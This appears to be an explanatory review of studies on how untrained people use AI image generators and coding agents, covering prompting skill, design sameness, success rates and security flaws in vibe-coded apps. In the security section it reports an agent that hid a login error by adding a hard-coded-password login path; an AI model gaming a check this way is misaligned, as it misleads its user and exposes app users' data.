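The experiment probably understates the value of training. Participants couldn't revise a prompt after seeing the result, which a professional would normally do many times. In the creative task, pictures also scored higher the more they differed from the original, so an ugly picture can score well. The generator, Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, was a fast model that is now well out of date.

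### Better models and better prompts

If newer generators need less skill, the artists' small lead might disappear. The first large experiment on this question dates from December 2023. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 1,893 people either OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. Participants had at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture.

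People using DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 in cosine similarity, and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts, the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. The pictures improved by 0.0084, which must be due to the model because the words were the same. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 added another 0.0079, so about half of the gain came from people changing how they wrote. When the researchers ran these longer prompts on DALL-E 2, they found no clear benefit, because the older model couldn't use the extra detail.

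A third group used a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt without telling the user. Their gain over DALL-E 2 was 0.0069, 58% smaller than the gain from DALL-E 3 without rewriting. GPT-4 often added details that weren't in the target picture or slightly changed the meaning. These changes hurt somebody who wants a particular image, though they might help somebody who has only a vague idea.

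Image generators have changed a lot since then. *AtelierEval* (2026) compared 24 novices and 24 skilled users on tasks that ranged from open requests to exact specifications and copying. The study ran everyone's prompts through four generators, including the old Stable Diffusion XL and Google's much newer Gemini 3 Pro Image. An AI judge scored each picture by the share of requirements it met.

With Stable Diffusion XL, the novices' pictures met 46% of the requirements and the skilled users' pictures met 65%. With the Gemini model, they met 58% and 85%. The newer generator helped both groups, but the gap between them grew from 19 to 27 points. Prompting skill evidently still matters with a better model, at least when people get only one attempt.

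Automatic rewriting had mixed effects here too. It narrowed skilled users' lead over novices in how good the pictures looked, but not in requirements met. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 rewrites prompts before it makes a picture, and Flux Pro, a generator of similar quality, does not. On a five-point scale for looks, skilled users led by about 1.0 with Flux Pro and 0.8 with GPT-Image-1. Their lead in requirements met was about the same with both, at 16 and 17 points.

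On the tasks with exact specifications, novices using GPT-Image-1 got worse results by writing their own prompts than the researchers got by pasting in the task description unchanged. The novices' pictures met 63% of the requirements, compared with 70% for the pasted description and 82% for skilled users. With Flux Pro, the novices managed 50% and the pasted description only 32%. A novice with a clear written brief may therefore do best to paste it in whole, but only if the generator can handle it.

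As in the earlier experiment, language models wrote decent prompts. Across all tasks and generators, pictures from their prompts met between 57% and 66% of the requirements, compared with 57% for novices and 77% for skilled users. But *AtelierEval* measures skill in writing prompts, so it can't show how much a design education would add. It also leaves out looking at the picture and asking for changes, which is how most people now work.

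Another approach is to ask the maker questions with pictures as answers, as in the system Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) built for *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*. Someone who types "an app icon for hiking" picks from pictures of a mountain, a backpack, a pair of boots and a trail. The system chooses each question to narrow down what the person wants, then writes the prompt. Among 128 people working on their own ideas, those who used it rated the match with what they had in mind 19.8% higher than those who wrote prompts by hand. This makes sense for untrained makers, who can often recognise a style they like without knowing its name.

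### Whether AI-made design looks alike

People often object that AI-made designs all look the same. Models fill the gaps in a request with common choices, and untrained makers leave more gaps. Shin, Lee and Gao (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, argue that untrained makers may make the web less varied by accepting these defaults. They recommend adding friction so that people stop and question the first version. Their paper analyses the risks but doesn't measure how alike the websites are.

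For their benchmark, Imteyaz and colleagues compared screenshots of the five tools' interfaces in pairs and calculated a distance for each pair, with smaller distances for more similar interfaces. For overall look, the average distance ranged from 0.119 between Claude and Vercel v0 to 0.151 between ChatGPT and Firebase Studio. For layout, it ranged from 0.181 to 0.211. Colour distances varied more from pair to pair. Imteyaz and colleagues take the narrow ranges for look and layout as a sign that the tools converge.

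The inference is weak because a narrow range of distances shows only that every pair of tools is about equally far apart, not that the tools are close together. The average distance for overall look is 0.137, but the benchmark has no equivalent figure for five human designers working on the same task, so it is unclear whether that distance is small. The ban on outside libraries may also have made the interfaces more alike.

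There is better evidence that a single model repeats itself. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) reports that web pages from language models tend to converge on one particular look and structure. Its experiment generated ten pages for each prompt and measured their variety with the Vendi Score, which roughly counts the different designs in a set. Ten identical pages score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10. Giving the models a design schema as well as the prompt raised the variety of both look and structure for every model tested.

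The sameness therefore comes partly from default settings. In *Generative UI*, replacing a short passage about style in the instructions changed the colours, fonts, images and icons throughout. *InfiniteWeb* (2026), a project that needed large numbers of varied websites to train AI agents, took colours, fonts and spacing from screenshots of real sites. An untrained maker can do something similar by uploading a picture of a style they like, although a close imitation of someone else's site isn't original either.

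AI can also narrow people's own ideas. Design fixation is psychologists' term for the tendency to stick to an example one has already seen. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested for it in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, a study run in May 2023 with 60 participants. After seeing an example with 14 distinctive features, each participant had 20 minutes to sketch as many ideas as possible for a chatbot's avatar. For inspiration, some could use the image generator Midjourney, some could use Google Images, and some had no help.

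The fixation score was the share of the example's 14 features that appeared in a sketch. The Midjourney group had the highest fixation. They also produced fewer ideas than the group without help, and their ideas were less varied and less original. Some participants put features of the example into their prompts, so the same features appeared in the pictures. Others moved away from the example but became fixated on Midjourney's pictures instead.

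The experiment used a now-outdated version of Midjourney, and people drew the final sketches by hand. But the explanation for its results doesn't depend much on picture quality. A more polished picture could be even harder to put out of mind, though testing that would take a new experiment.

Goree and colleagues found that websites were becoming more alike long before generative AI, and templates already left untrained makers little choice. This is a common and good reply to critics who compare AI-made websites with an imagined web full of original ones. An AI tool gives a café owner more freedom than the template they would otherwise have filled in.

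But the reply doesn't show that AI leaves variety unchanged. A business that used to hire a designer and now accepts a model's first suggestion may end up with a more ordinary website. The effect on variety depends on how many makers come from each group, and none of these studies counted them. The variety of images on sale is a separate question, which market data can answer better than laboratory experiments.

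### Usable, accessible and original

For simple tasks, the output is usually usable. The students in the study by Romero and colleagues found the AI screens clear and efficient, and the managers using Figma Make could build a working panel that many could not have made by hand. The output is weakest when the user makes a mistake or changes their mind. An untrained maker can find some of these faults without any design knowledge by silently watching two or three people use the app, even when they struggle. Most of the research also lacks this kind of test, relying on ratings, checklists and screenshots rather than on patients or teachers trying to get something done.

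Accessibility is much less certain. The styling tasks in the benchmark by Imteyaz and colleagues drew partly on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, and the tools followed about 74% of the principles in those tasks. That is encouraging for things like colour and readability, but the researchers did not do a full accessibility audit. The tools' poor results on functional tasks also suggest that people who rely on a keyboard or a screen reader may have trouble using the interfaces.

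Some of the standard is easy to check. For example, ordinary text must have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background. Black on white has a ratio of 21 to 1, while a fashionable mid-grey on white can have less than 3 to 1. Free programs such as Lighthouse and axe-core find faults like this automatically. They can't check whether a blind patient would understand the medicine schedule when a screen reader reads it aloud, so a person still has to test the app with one. Until then, the maker shouldn't assume that the app is accessible, regardless of the tool's explanation.

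Originality is the weakest of the three by default, though makers can improve it with a reference picture or a more specific request. It matters less for the nurse's medicine schedule, which benefits from looking familiar because patients already know how such a page works. It matters more for a café's logo, which has to set the café apart from the one across the street that may have used the same generator. In the experiment by Eisenmann and colleagues, artists produced a more varied set of pictures than laypeople did with the same tool, so training still seems to help when work needs to be original. Whether clients will pay for that training, and what that means for designers' jobs, depends on more than quality.

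## What an untrained person must bring to get working software

Trained artists did only slightly better than laypeople when both used the same image generator. Small errors matter more in software. A logo with one odd curve is still usable, but one wrong rule in a medicine scheduling program can cause a patient to take a dose twice, and a nurse who can't read code can't find that rule by inspecting the program.

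But the nurse knows a lot about medicines, and a programmer usually doesn't. The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on which kind of knowledge matters more. In one, people in other occupations succeeded with a coding agent almost as often as software professionals. In the other, by Thorgeirsson and colleagues, students who knew more computer science built better apps, although none of them could see the code.

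### 400,000 sessions with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It includes only sessions in which a person exchanged messages with the agent, not automated use. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model classified each transcript, and the researchers saw only totals for groups of users.

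The model inferred each user's occupation from clues such as file names, vocabulary and documents in the session. Anthropic instructed it not to treat coding as a sign of a coding job, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts is classified under legal occupations. In about 30% of sessions, the model found too few clues to name an occupation.

The model rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and which of the two tended to correct the other. The rating applies to the task, not to the person's career. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules an account reconciliation script must enforce and notice the month-end case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question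 about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

The model then judged whether the user had achieved their goal. Anthropic counts a session as a "verified success" only if the transcript also contains hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit (a saved change in the project's history) or a message from the user confirming that the result works.

In sessions that added or changed code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Including partial successes, the rates were 89% and 88%. All of the ten largest occupational groups were within seven percentage points of the software group on verified success, and managers did slightly better than that group.

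The user's rated expertise made a bigger difference:

| Outcome | Users rated novice | Users with higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
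| Abandoned, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

A troubled session shows clear evidence that something went wrong, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. Anthropic calls it abandoned if it failed and produced no code. The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user had a software job. Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the problem seems to be enough to get most of the benefit.

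Users who knew more also got more from each message. A novice's message typically led Claude to take about five actions and produce 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. This division would suit the nurse, who can decide that a missed dose should stay on the screen without knowing how to program that.

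### Problems with judging skill and success from one transcript

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people outside software believe they can use it, though it lists many of the study's weaknesses itself. The most serious one, which has little to do with the company's motives, is that the same kind of model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and nobody tested the users' knowledge separately. If a user spots a wrong total and gets Claude to fix it, the user looks more expert and the session is also more likely to succeed. Some of the link between expertise and success may therefore come from the way Anthropic measured them.

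The verified success measure also favours people with programmers' habits. A professional commits finished work almost automatically, and the commit counts as evidence of success. The nurse might click through the new page, see that it works and close the window, which leaves no hard evidence in the transcript. This may be why the gap between software professionals and everyone else shrinks from five percentage points to one when partial successes count. Habit can't explain the whole gap for novices, because even on the looser measure their sessions failed 23% of the time, compared with 8–9% for users rated intermediate or above.

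The abandonment figures are harder to interpret. Experts ran into trouble less often, and when they did, the work was worth about twice as much by Anthropic's estimate, so it was probably harder. Novices may have been giving up on fairly routine problems. But someone who abandons one session can start another later, which the study can't track. In the survey for *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), non-developers, novices and professionals all reported giving up on messy or faulty AI code at similar, moderate rates. People may misremember their own habits, but the survey is a reason not to treat the 19% as the share of beginners who quit for good.

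Claude Code's users also chose to use it. Many work from a command line, where they type instructions instead of clicking, and an accountant who is happy to do that is probably unusual among accountants. Some people without software jobs can program well, such as a biologist who has written data analysis scripts for years. The 29% success rate therefore applies to people without software jobs, and the rate for untrained makers may be quite different.

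In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), social scientists who had already taken up coding agents produced more research than those who had not. Starting in March 2026, the company also ran a randomised experiment with people who hadn't yet adopted an agent, giving 400 of them Claude Code for two months. After six months, those 400 had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. A gain may still appear, because papers take a long time. But the early adopters chose to use agents, so their higher output is poor evidence of what the tool does for everybody else.

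The gap between projects and papers also matters for the study of Claude Code sessions. A session can end with passing tests and a happy user who never opens the program again. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell whether people used or discarded the code.

Anthropic's ratings don't separate domain expertise from coding proficiency well enough to support its conclusion that the first, not the second, makes people effective with the tool. Expertise at repairing a web server, for example, is technical knowledge, and Anthropic's own example of an expert request shows deep familiarity with a project's code. The accountant who has never used Python illustrates what domain expertise alone might do, but the study doesn't report how many experts were like the accountant.

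### Students who built apps without seeing the code

In a study presented at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers, Thorgeirsson and colleagues tested the students' skills separately from their apps. This avoids the problem of judging both from one transcript. The researchers also preregistered their main questions.

Each student answered 12 computer science questions about programs in pseudocode, an invented notation that doesn't favour people who know a particular programming language. They also had 20 minutes to explain a technical concept in writing to an educated reader outside the field, and two graders scored each essay independently.

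The students then received working sample apps to explore. They had to get the AI agent to copy an app or add features to it, using only written requests. One app was a meal planner and another handled courses and exams. A third had deliberately meaningless labels, so that a student couldn't just ask for "a meal planner" and let the model fill in the rest. The researchers gave no written specification, because students could have pasted it into the chat. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. One researcher scored every required feature on a four-point scale without knowing who had made the app.

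The average score was 0.45 out of 1, and the best student averaged 0.83 over the three tasks. Several students ran out of time when they were close to a solution.

To see what the correlation of 0.39 between computer science and app scores means in practice, one can start with the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average. It was 0.24 for the computer science test, or about three questions out of 12, and 0.19 for the apps. A student who was one standard deviation better at computer science would be expected to score

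0.39 × 0.19 ≈ 0.07

higher on the apps, or seven points out of a hundred. For writing, the correlation of 0.29 gives between five and six points for an essay that was 11 points better on a scale of 100.

If you pick two of the students at random, and the scores follow a bell curve, the one who knows more computer science makes the better apps about 63% of the time. The better writer does so about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These differences would be noticeable between two large classes of students, but they are little help in predicting whether one particular nurse will succeed. Computer science knowledge and writing skill together accounted for 21% of the variation in app scores. Everything else, including luck and errors in the tests, accounted for the rest.

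The result for writing is the less certain of the two. When the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability, the correlation between essay writing and app scores fell to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant. The quality of the students' prompts mattered more. An expert who didn't know the students' results graded the prompts for qualities such as clarity and coherence, and these grades correlated with app scores at 0.48. Statistically, prompt quality accounted for about half of the link between essay writing and app scores. That makes sense, since someone can write a good essay and still forget to tell the AI what a button should do.

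Frequent use of AI didn't seem to teach this skill. Students who used language models more often did somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.26). Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that weaker writers may turn to AI more, or that relying on it may weaken people's ability to express themselves, but they can't tell which from their data.

The researchers suggest that computer science helps even when the code is hidden because it teaches people to break a problem into parts and gives them words for what they want. For example, a nurse might ask for an app that "remembers the patient", which could mean several things. Someone with a little computing knowledge is more likely to ask for an app that saves each patient's list so that it is still there when the page reloads.

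### Why the two studies don't conflict

All 100 students had passed an introductory computer science course and had used language models for programming, so none was untrained. The study therefore compares people who know some computer science with people who know more. Including complete beginners might have produced a stronger correlation, but nobody tested that. Anthropic compared occupations, which are a much rougher measure of what people know. It would have counted the biologist who programs well outside the software group, even though that person would have scored highly on the students' test.

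Another difference is that Claude Code users worked on their own problems and could usually tell whether the result was what they needed, while the students had to reproduce somebody else's app. The researchers deliberately chose apps that required no special background, so expertise in a field such as nursing would not have helped. That left more room for computing knowledge and clear writing to matter.

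People who set their own goals can choose easier ones. Suppose an accountant wants a script that renames files and an engineer wants to rebuild a payment system. If both get what they wanted, both sessions count as successes. People in different occupations could therefore have similar success rates even if they differ in what they can build. The students all worked on the same list of features under a time limit, so a missing feature counted equally against each of them.

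Better models might reduce the need for computing knowledge, and Claude Code users had newer models than the students did. However, Anthropic found that the five-point gap between software professionals and everyone else stayed the same over the seven months, even though both groups succeeded more often by the end.

Other research doesn't yet show how much training matters. In the review by Siddeeq and colleagues, 78% of the 144 relevant sources described vibe coding for novices or non-programmers, and 53% described it for experts. These figures only count which groups the sources discussed, and the reviewers found no basis for concluding how the two groups differ.

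### Consultants who had never written code

An older experiment did compare non-programmers with and without AI. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes a trial with consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in March and April 2024. The consultants were randomly assigned to two groups. One could use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, and the other had to rely on ordinary web searches and programming forums. Both groups first received a short training session. The 487 people who finished the trial each did two of three data science tasks, with 90 minutes per task. As a benchmark, 44 of the firm's data scientists did the tasks without AI.

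In the coding task, participants had to write Python to clean and combine two sets of sales data and find the top five customers in a given month. According to BCG, consultants who had never written code reached 84% of the data scientists' benchmark with ChatGPT and 29% without it. Many of those without ChatGPT did little more than open the files and tidy the first few entries.

The 84% is the share of steps that were correct. The right answer required ten correct steps, and only five of the 167 people in the ChatGPT group who handed in the task got everything right. Nobody in the other group did. ChatGPT helped beginners get most steps right, but a sales report with one wrong step can still name the wrong customers.

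Prior coding experience still helped people who had ChatGPT. On all three tasks, including one that involved no coding, those with moderate experience did 10 to 20 percentage points better than those with little or none. BCG suggests that programming teaches people to divide a problem into pieces they can check, and Thorgeirsson and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their students. As in that study, people who had learned to code may also differ in other ways.

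Most of the consultants also knew how to clean data with tools that need no code, so they could recognise a sensible result even when they couldn't read the program that produced it. BCG warns that people without such domain expertise will miss obvious mistakes.

After the tasks, the consultants answered technical questions without AI. Those who had used ChatGPT did no better than the others, so making a program with its help hadn't taught them much about programming. But they had worked for only a few hours and didn't know a test was coming. A teacher who maintains an app for a year might learn much more.

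The early version of the paper reports that consultants with ChatGPT did as well as the data scientists on the coding task. In the newer version, *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles and colleagues reject the idea that the consultants matched the experts. The version of ChatGPT used in the study is also long out of date. The researchers chose tasks that it couldn't solve on its own, but a coding agent from late 2026 might well complete the Python task from a pasted description.

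### A day of watching beginners

*Can you feel the vibes?* (Gama, Calegario and colleagues, 2025) shows how beginners work with these tools over several hours, which transcripts and test scores don't. It studies a one-day hackathon at a Brazilian public university, where 31 undergraduates worked in nine teams, and each team had about five hours to turn an idea into an app. Five teams had only computing students, and four also had students from fields such as film and design. The researchers watched the teams at work, surveyed 27 of the students and interviewed ten.

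The teams got started quickly. One information systems student estimated that a single prompt had produced about 80% of the solution. The mentors were available all day, but nobody asked them for technical help. At the end, 19 of the 27 students considered their app mostly or completely functional. Only three thought it had no bugs; 22 reported a small or moderate number, and two reported severe ones.

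Computing knowledge helped in the last part of the work. The computing teams started from the generated code, then fixed bugs and extended it by hand. One team divided its problems into those a prompt could solve and those that needed manual work. An untrained maker can only prompt again, reword the prompt or do without the feature.

Prompts improved during the day. Several students said they wrote longer and more careful requests after the first errors, and one mentioned learning designers' terms for parts of a page, such as "card" and "footer". Some had ChatGPT rewrite each request before they sent it to an app builder. In an earlier study, *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (Gama et al., 2025), computing students built a web app with Replit, which doesn't show the code unless the user asks for it. The paper reports that the less experienced students wrote vaguer prompts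 and relied on them more, while the advanced students gave specific instructions and more often looked at the code and changed it.

Knowledge of the people who would use the app mattered too. One winning project was a map of safe places for LGBTQ+ people, and a team member felt that ChatGPT missed part of the social context. The design students helped decide how the apps should work for their users.

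The hackathon provides limited evidence about untrained makers. Only four of the 27 survey respondents came from outside computing, and those in mixed teams could leave technical problems to a teammate. Students rated their own apps at the end of an enjoyable day, and members of the same team rated the same app. Nobody followed the apps afterwards. The event shows how beginners can build a working demonstration in a day, but not whether a film student alone could have made something that other people could depend on.

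A small pilot suggests that people improve the result even when an agent does all the programming. In *VibeJam* (Balepur, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 13 junior students built websites with an agent's help, and their websites were better than those agents made alone on the same tasks. The pilot can't show which of the students' contributions made the difference.

### Domain expertise and coding knowledge

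As with the school-trips app, domain expertise helps most in deciding what the program should do and in judging whether it does it. In between, the maker has to turn that expertise into requests an agent can carry out, and find a way forward when the agent gets stuck. Some understanding of how programs work appears to help with this, even if the maker never reads the code.

Ong and colleagues, clinicians with varying programming experience, go further and call a grounding in coding and software development "perhaps the most essential requirement" for getting good results from AI. One of their reasons is that a beginner can't tell when the structure of the code is getting tangled. The app still runs, so its maker feels confident and keeps adding features, until a small change in one place breaks something in another. Their advice comes from experience, and they didn't measure how much a grounding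 in coding improves the result.

Much of that advice requires habits more than the ability to write code. It includes starting with the simplest version that does the main job, asking for one small change at a time, and saving a copy whenever the app works. For the medicine schedule, the nurse could get one drug to appear at the right hours and save that version before adding a second drug. If a change goes wrong, the nurse can return to the last good copy without understanding what broke. The advice also includes trying unusual cases, such as a patient who starts treatment late in the evening. A clinician could learn these habits in much less time than a programming course takes, though they don't replace an expert's check when a mistake could harm a patient.

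A far larger experiment may soon give better estimates. Stanford University researchers registered it in the AEA RCT Registry in August 2026 as *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026). They randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an IT company in India to work with no AI, a weaker AI tool or a stronger one. These include 2,556 people in jobs such as sales and marketing, who typically can't code and were all given one of the two AI tools. Everyone was to spend a day on the same kind of programming tasks, half of them with a precise specification and half with only the transcript of an interview in which a non-technical colleague explains what they need. Working from the transcript is close to turning a nurse's wishes into a program. The researchers had published no results when they registered the design.

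The planned experiment would test whether AI helps people more if they know more about coding, have longer careers, use AI more skilfully or reason better. It wouldn't test domain expertise, and every task involves the same document-management program, so it can't show how far knowledge of a problem makes up for not knowing how to code. To test that, researchers could give the same agent to nurses who can't program and to programmers who have never worked on a ward, ask both groups to make a medicine schedule, and have patients try the results.

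## Security and maintenance faults that untrained makers miss

Patients trying out a medicine-schedule app would probably notice a dose at the wrong hour, but they wouldn't notice that a stranger could read their prescriptions, because the app would still work normally.

### A database that anyone can read

Suppose the nurse's app keeps every patient's prescriptions in one table on Supabase, a hosted database service popular with vibe coders. When a patient called Ana logs in, her browser sends the database a request for her rows. The request includes a key that identifies the app. This key is in the page's code, so any visitor can find it with a browser's built-in tools.

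*Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, explains that a visible key is safe if the database has row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each user may read or change. Here the rule would give logged-in patients only their own rows. Without any rules, a stranger can copy the key, leave out the part of the request that limits it to Ana, and receive the whole table.

| Request | Result with the rule | Result without the rule |
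|---|---|---|
| Ana logs in and opens the schedule | Ana's medicines | Ana's medicines |
| Ben logs in and opens the schedule | Ben's medicines | Ben's medicines |
| A stranger queries the database directly | Nothing | Every patient's medicines |

A careful nurse would test the first two cases, and both look right whether or not the fault is present. Visiting the site without logging in doesn't reveal it either, because the login screen still appears. The fault shows up only when someone bypasses the page, and a maker who has never heard of row-level security has no reason to try that.

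Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had this fault in early 2026. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, said he "didn't write one line of code" for the site, according to SecurityBrief UK. Wiz found the key in the site's code and could read and change the entire database. CPO Magazine reports that the fault exposed about 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,000 private messages. A token works much like a password, so a stranger could have posted as another user's agent. Some of the messages contained users' keys for other services, such as OpenAI's, which put accounts outside Moltbook at risk. Moltbook secured the database within hours of Wiz's report.

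### How beginners and professionals check

In February 2026, *From Prompting to Verification* surveyed 162 vibe coders about their habits. The sample had 54 non-developers, 54 novices who had taken a course or made small projects, and 54 professionals. The table gives each group's median agreement with five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, shortened | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
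|---|---|---|---|
| I can build things I otherwise couldn't | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| The code is often fragile | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| I run code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The groups had similar opinions of the code but differed in what they could do about its faults. About 45% of professionals said they always check the code before use, and about 45% of novices said they often do. Non-developers checked less often, and they were the only group in which anyone said they never check. The paper concludes that vibe coding has given more people access to software creation, but the ability to evaluate the result has not spread equally. Because the survey took place at one point in time, it can't show whether the gap between groups is growing.

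These answers may understate the gap, since "checking" can mean reading the code or just clicking through the app. A non-developer who always clicks through the app would still miss the open database. People who did more coding without AI reported checking more often, and once the researchers accounted for such habits, the group people belonged to made no significant difference. Practice therefore seems to matter more than job title, though these findings rely on self-reports.

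Professionals who use agents often keep much closer control. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers at work and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. All had at least three years' professional experience. The 11 who were building something new decided on the design themselves or revised the agent's plan. Nine developers working in fields they knew well reviewed every change the agent made. One gave the agent a long plan but told it to carry out only the first step.

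Three others worked on unfamiliar tasks and behaved a little more like vibe coders. They let the agent lead and didn't necessarily read its code, but they watched its decisions closely. Two of them refused to let it install extra software packages, and the third used a debugger (a tool for examining a program as it runs) to find a fault. An untrained maker could be just as cautious but would struggle to know which package to refuse.

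Huang and colleagues didn't test whether the supervised code was safer. Developers may also take more care while researchers are watching, and each session lasted only 45 minutes. Their study shows how experienced people try to prevent faults, but the time they spend on review limits how much they can produce.

### Where the 45% figure comes from

Articles about vibe coding often say that about 45% of AI-written code fails security tests. The figure comes from *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks*, a press release of 30 July 2025 from Veracode, which sells security testing and repair tools. Veracode gave more than 100 language models 80 pieces of unfinished code, each of which a model could complete safely or unsafely. Its own scanner found a security flaw in 45% of the results.

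Veracode chose the tasks because they were known to lead to such flaws. The 45% figure is therefore a failure rate on risky tasks, not the share of apps or of all AI-written code that is unsafe. The models also completed a block of code in isolation, while a coding agent can run its code and correct it.

The rate had barely changed a year later. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives an average of 44%, with 32% for the best model, GPT-5.5. Results varied widely by type of flaw. Models avoided SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form, 83% of the time, but avoided cross-site scripting only 15% of the time. In cross-site scripting, an attacker might enter a small program in a comment box, and the site then runs it in the browser of everyone who reads the comment.

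Academic benchmarks also check whether the code works. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 186 requests for new features in real software projects and tested the results separately for function and security. SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working solutions. It got 57% of the features to work, but only 11.8% of the features were both working and secure, so about four in five working features had a security flaw. In one case, the login code responded faster when an account existed, so an attacker could time the responses to find out who had an account.

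In every task, a human programmer had once written the flaw that the security tests check for. By design, then, the original programmers would have scored zero on security, so the benchmark can't show that agents are worse than people. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result, with the best agent producing correct and secure solutions to 23.8% of 105 tasks in C and C++. Those languages are uncommon in web apps, so the result is less relevant to untrained makers.

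### Faults in apps already online

Audits of finished apps are more relevant. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) studied a random sample of 200 live web apps made almost entirely with Claude Code or Lovable. AI tools searched the code for weaknesses, and two of the researchers then confirmed that an attacker could exploit them. The team found 1,186 flaws and rated about two-thirds high or critical. Of the 200 apps, 91% had at least one flaw and 64% had a fault in access control, the type of fault in the nurse's database.

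More than half of the flaws broke a security rule that the request hadn't mentioned. Others began as shortcuts. One app's login code looked up the user's email address and let the person in, with a note to add the password check later. In another app, an agent bypassed a login error by creating a second way to log in with a fixed password, so the person testing the app would have seen the error disappear.

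All 200 apps had public code on GitHub, and Deng and colleagues didn't know how much training the makers had. They also had no matching sample of apps written without AI, so the 91% figure doesn't show how much of the problem is due to AI.

Security companies have scanned far more apps, but less thoroughly. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the German company Crissy Field scanned 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase, collected between December 2025 and September 2026. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to visitors who hadn't logged in. Many may have been meant to, for example to display a café's menu. A better measure of privacy problems is the 7,403 projects, about 21% of the total, whose records included email addresses, although some of those addresses may be public contacts. One forum exposed more than 80,000 user profiles.

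A September 2026 scan by another company, UpGuard, gives a much lower rate. Loupia (2026) reports in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* that UpGuard could read 16,326 Supabase databases without a password, and that more than half contained personal data. According to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, UpGuard checked about 300,000 websites, which makes the rate about 5%. But the scan requested only a table named "users" from each site, so it would have missed open tables with other names. The sample also wasn't limited to apps made with AI.

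Some apps are exposed even though their code has no faults. *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (Axios, May 2026) reported that the company Red Access had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable, Replit and similar tools. About 5,000 of them (1.3%) contained sensitive company data. Some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting.

### Automatic checks, newer models and spreadsheets

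App builders now check for some of these faults, and Lovable's security scan can also repair problems automatically, according to *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025). None of the studies measures how many leaks such scans prevent, and Crissy Field found thousands of exposed Lovable projects after Lovable added the scan. A scan can easily detect a table with no access rules, but a bad rule is harder to detect because whether a rule is safe depends on the app. A rule that lets every logged-in user read every record is fine for a shared recipe book, but in a medical app it would let patients read each other's prescriptions.

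Deng and colleagues showed in an experiment that extra security instructions help. For 70 of the flaws, they went back to the point just before each one appeared and asked an agent running a newer model, GPT-5.6-Terra, for the same feature.

| Change from the basic set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None (short, non-expert prompt) | 26% |
| Prompt also asks for code "ready for production" | 11% |
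| Agent also has security guidance | 12% |
| Long, technical prompt | 46% |
| Weaker model | 40% |
| Stronger model | 26% |

Adding the few words about production is an unusually easy precaution, and a nurse could do it with any request. The technical prompt probably did harm because the agent followed its details too literally. Even at an 11% risk, an app with six places where such a flaw could appear has about a 50% chance of at least one, if the risks are independent (1 − 0.89⁶). At 26%, the chance is about 84%. In a fifth of the runs that went wrong, the agent's output had acknowledged the risk, so a warning did not guarantee a safe result.

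The evidence that newer models make fewer security errors is mixed. GPT-5.6-Terra usually avoided the old flaws, but the researchers had picked cases that went wrong the first time, so the original models might also have avoided many of them on a second try. Veracode's average hardly changed in a year, although one model did better than the rest. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro produced many more working features than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on tasks that all the tested models could solve, a smaller share of its solutions was secure (21%, compared with 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro). Makers at the end of 2026 have newer models than any of these, so current error rates may be lower.

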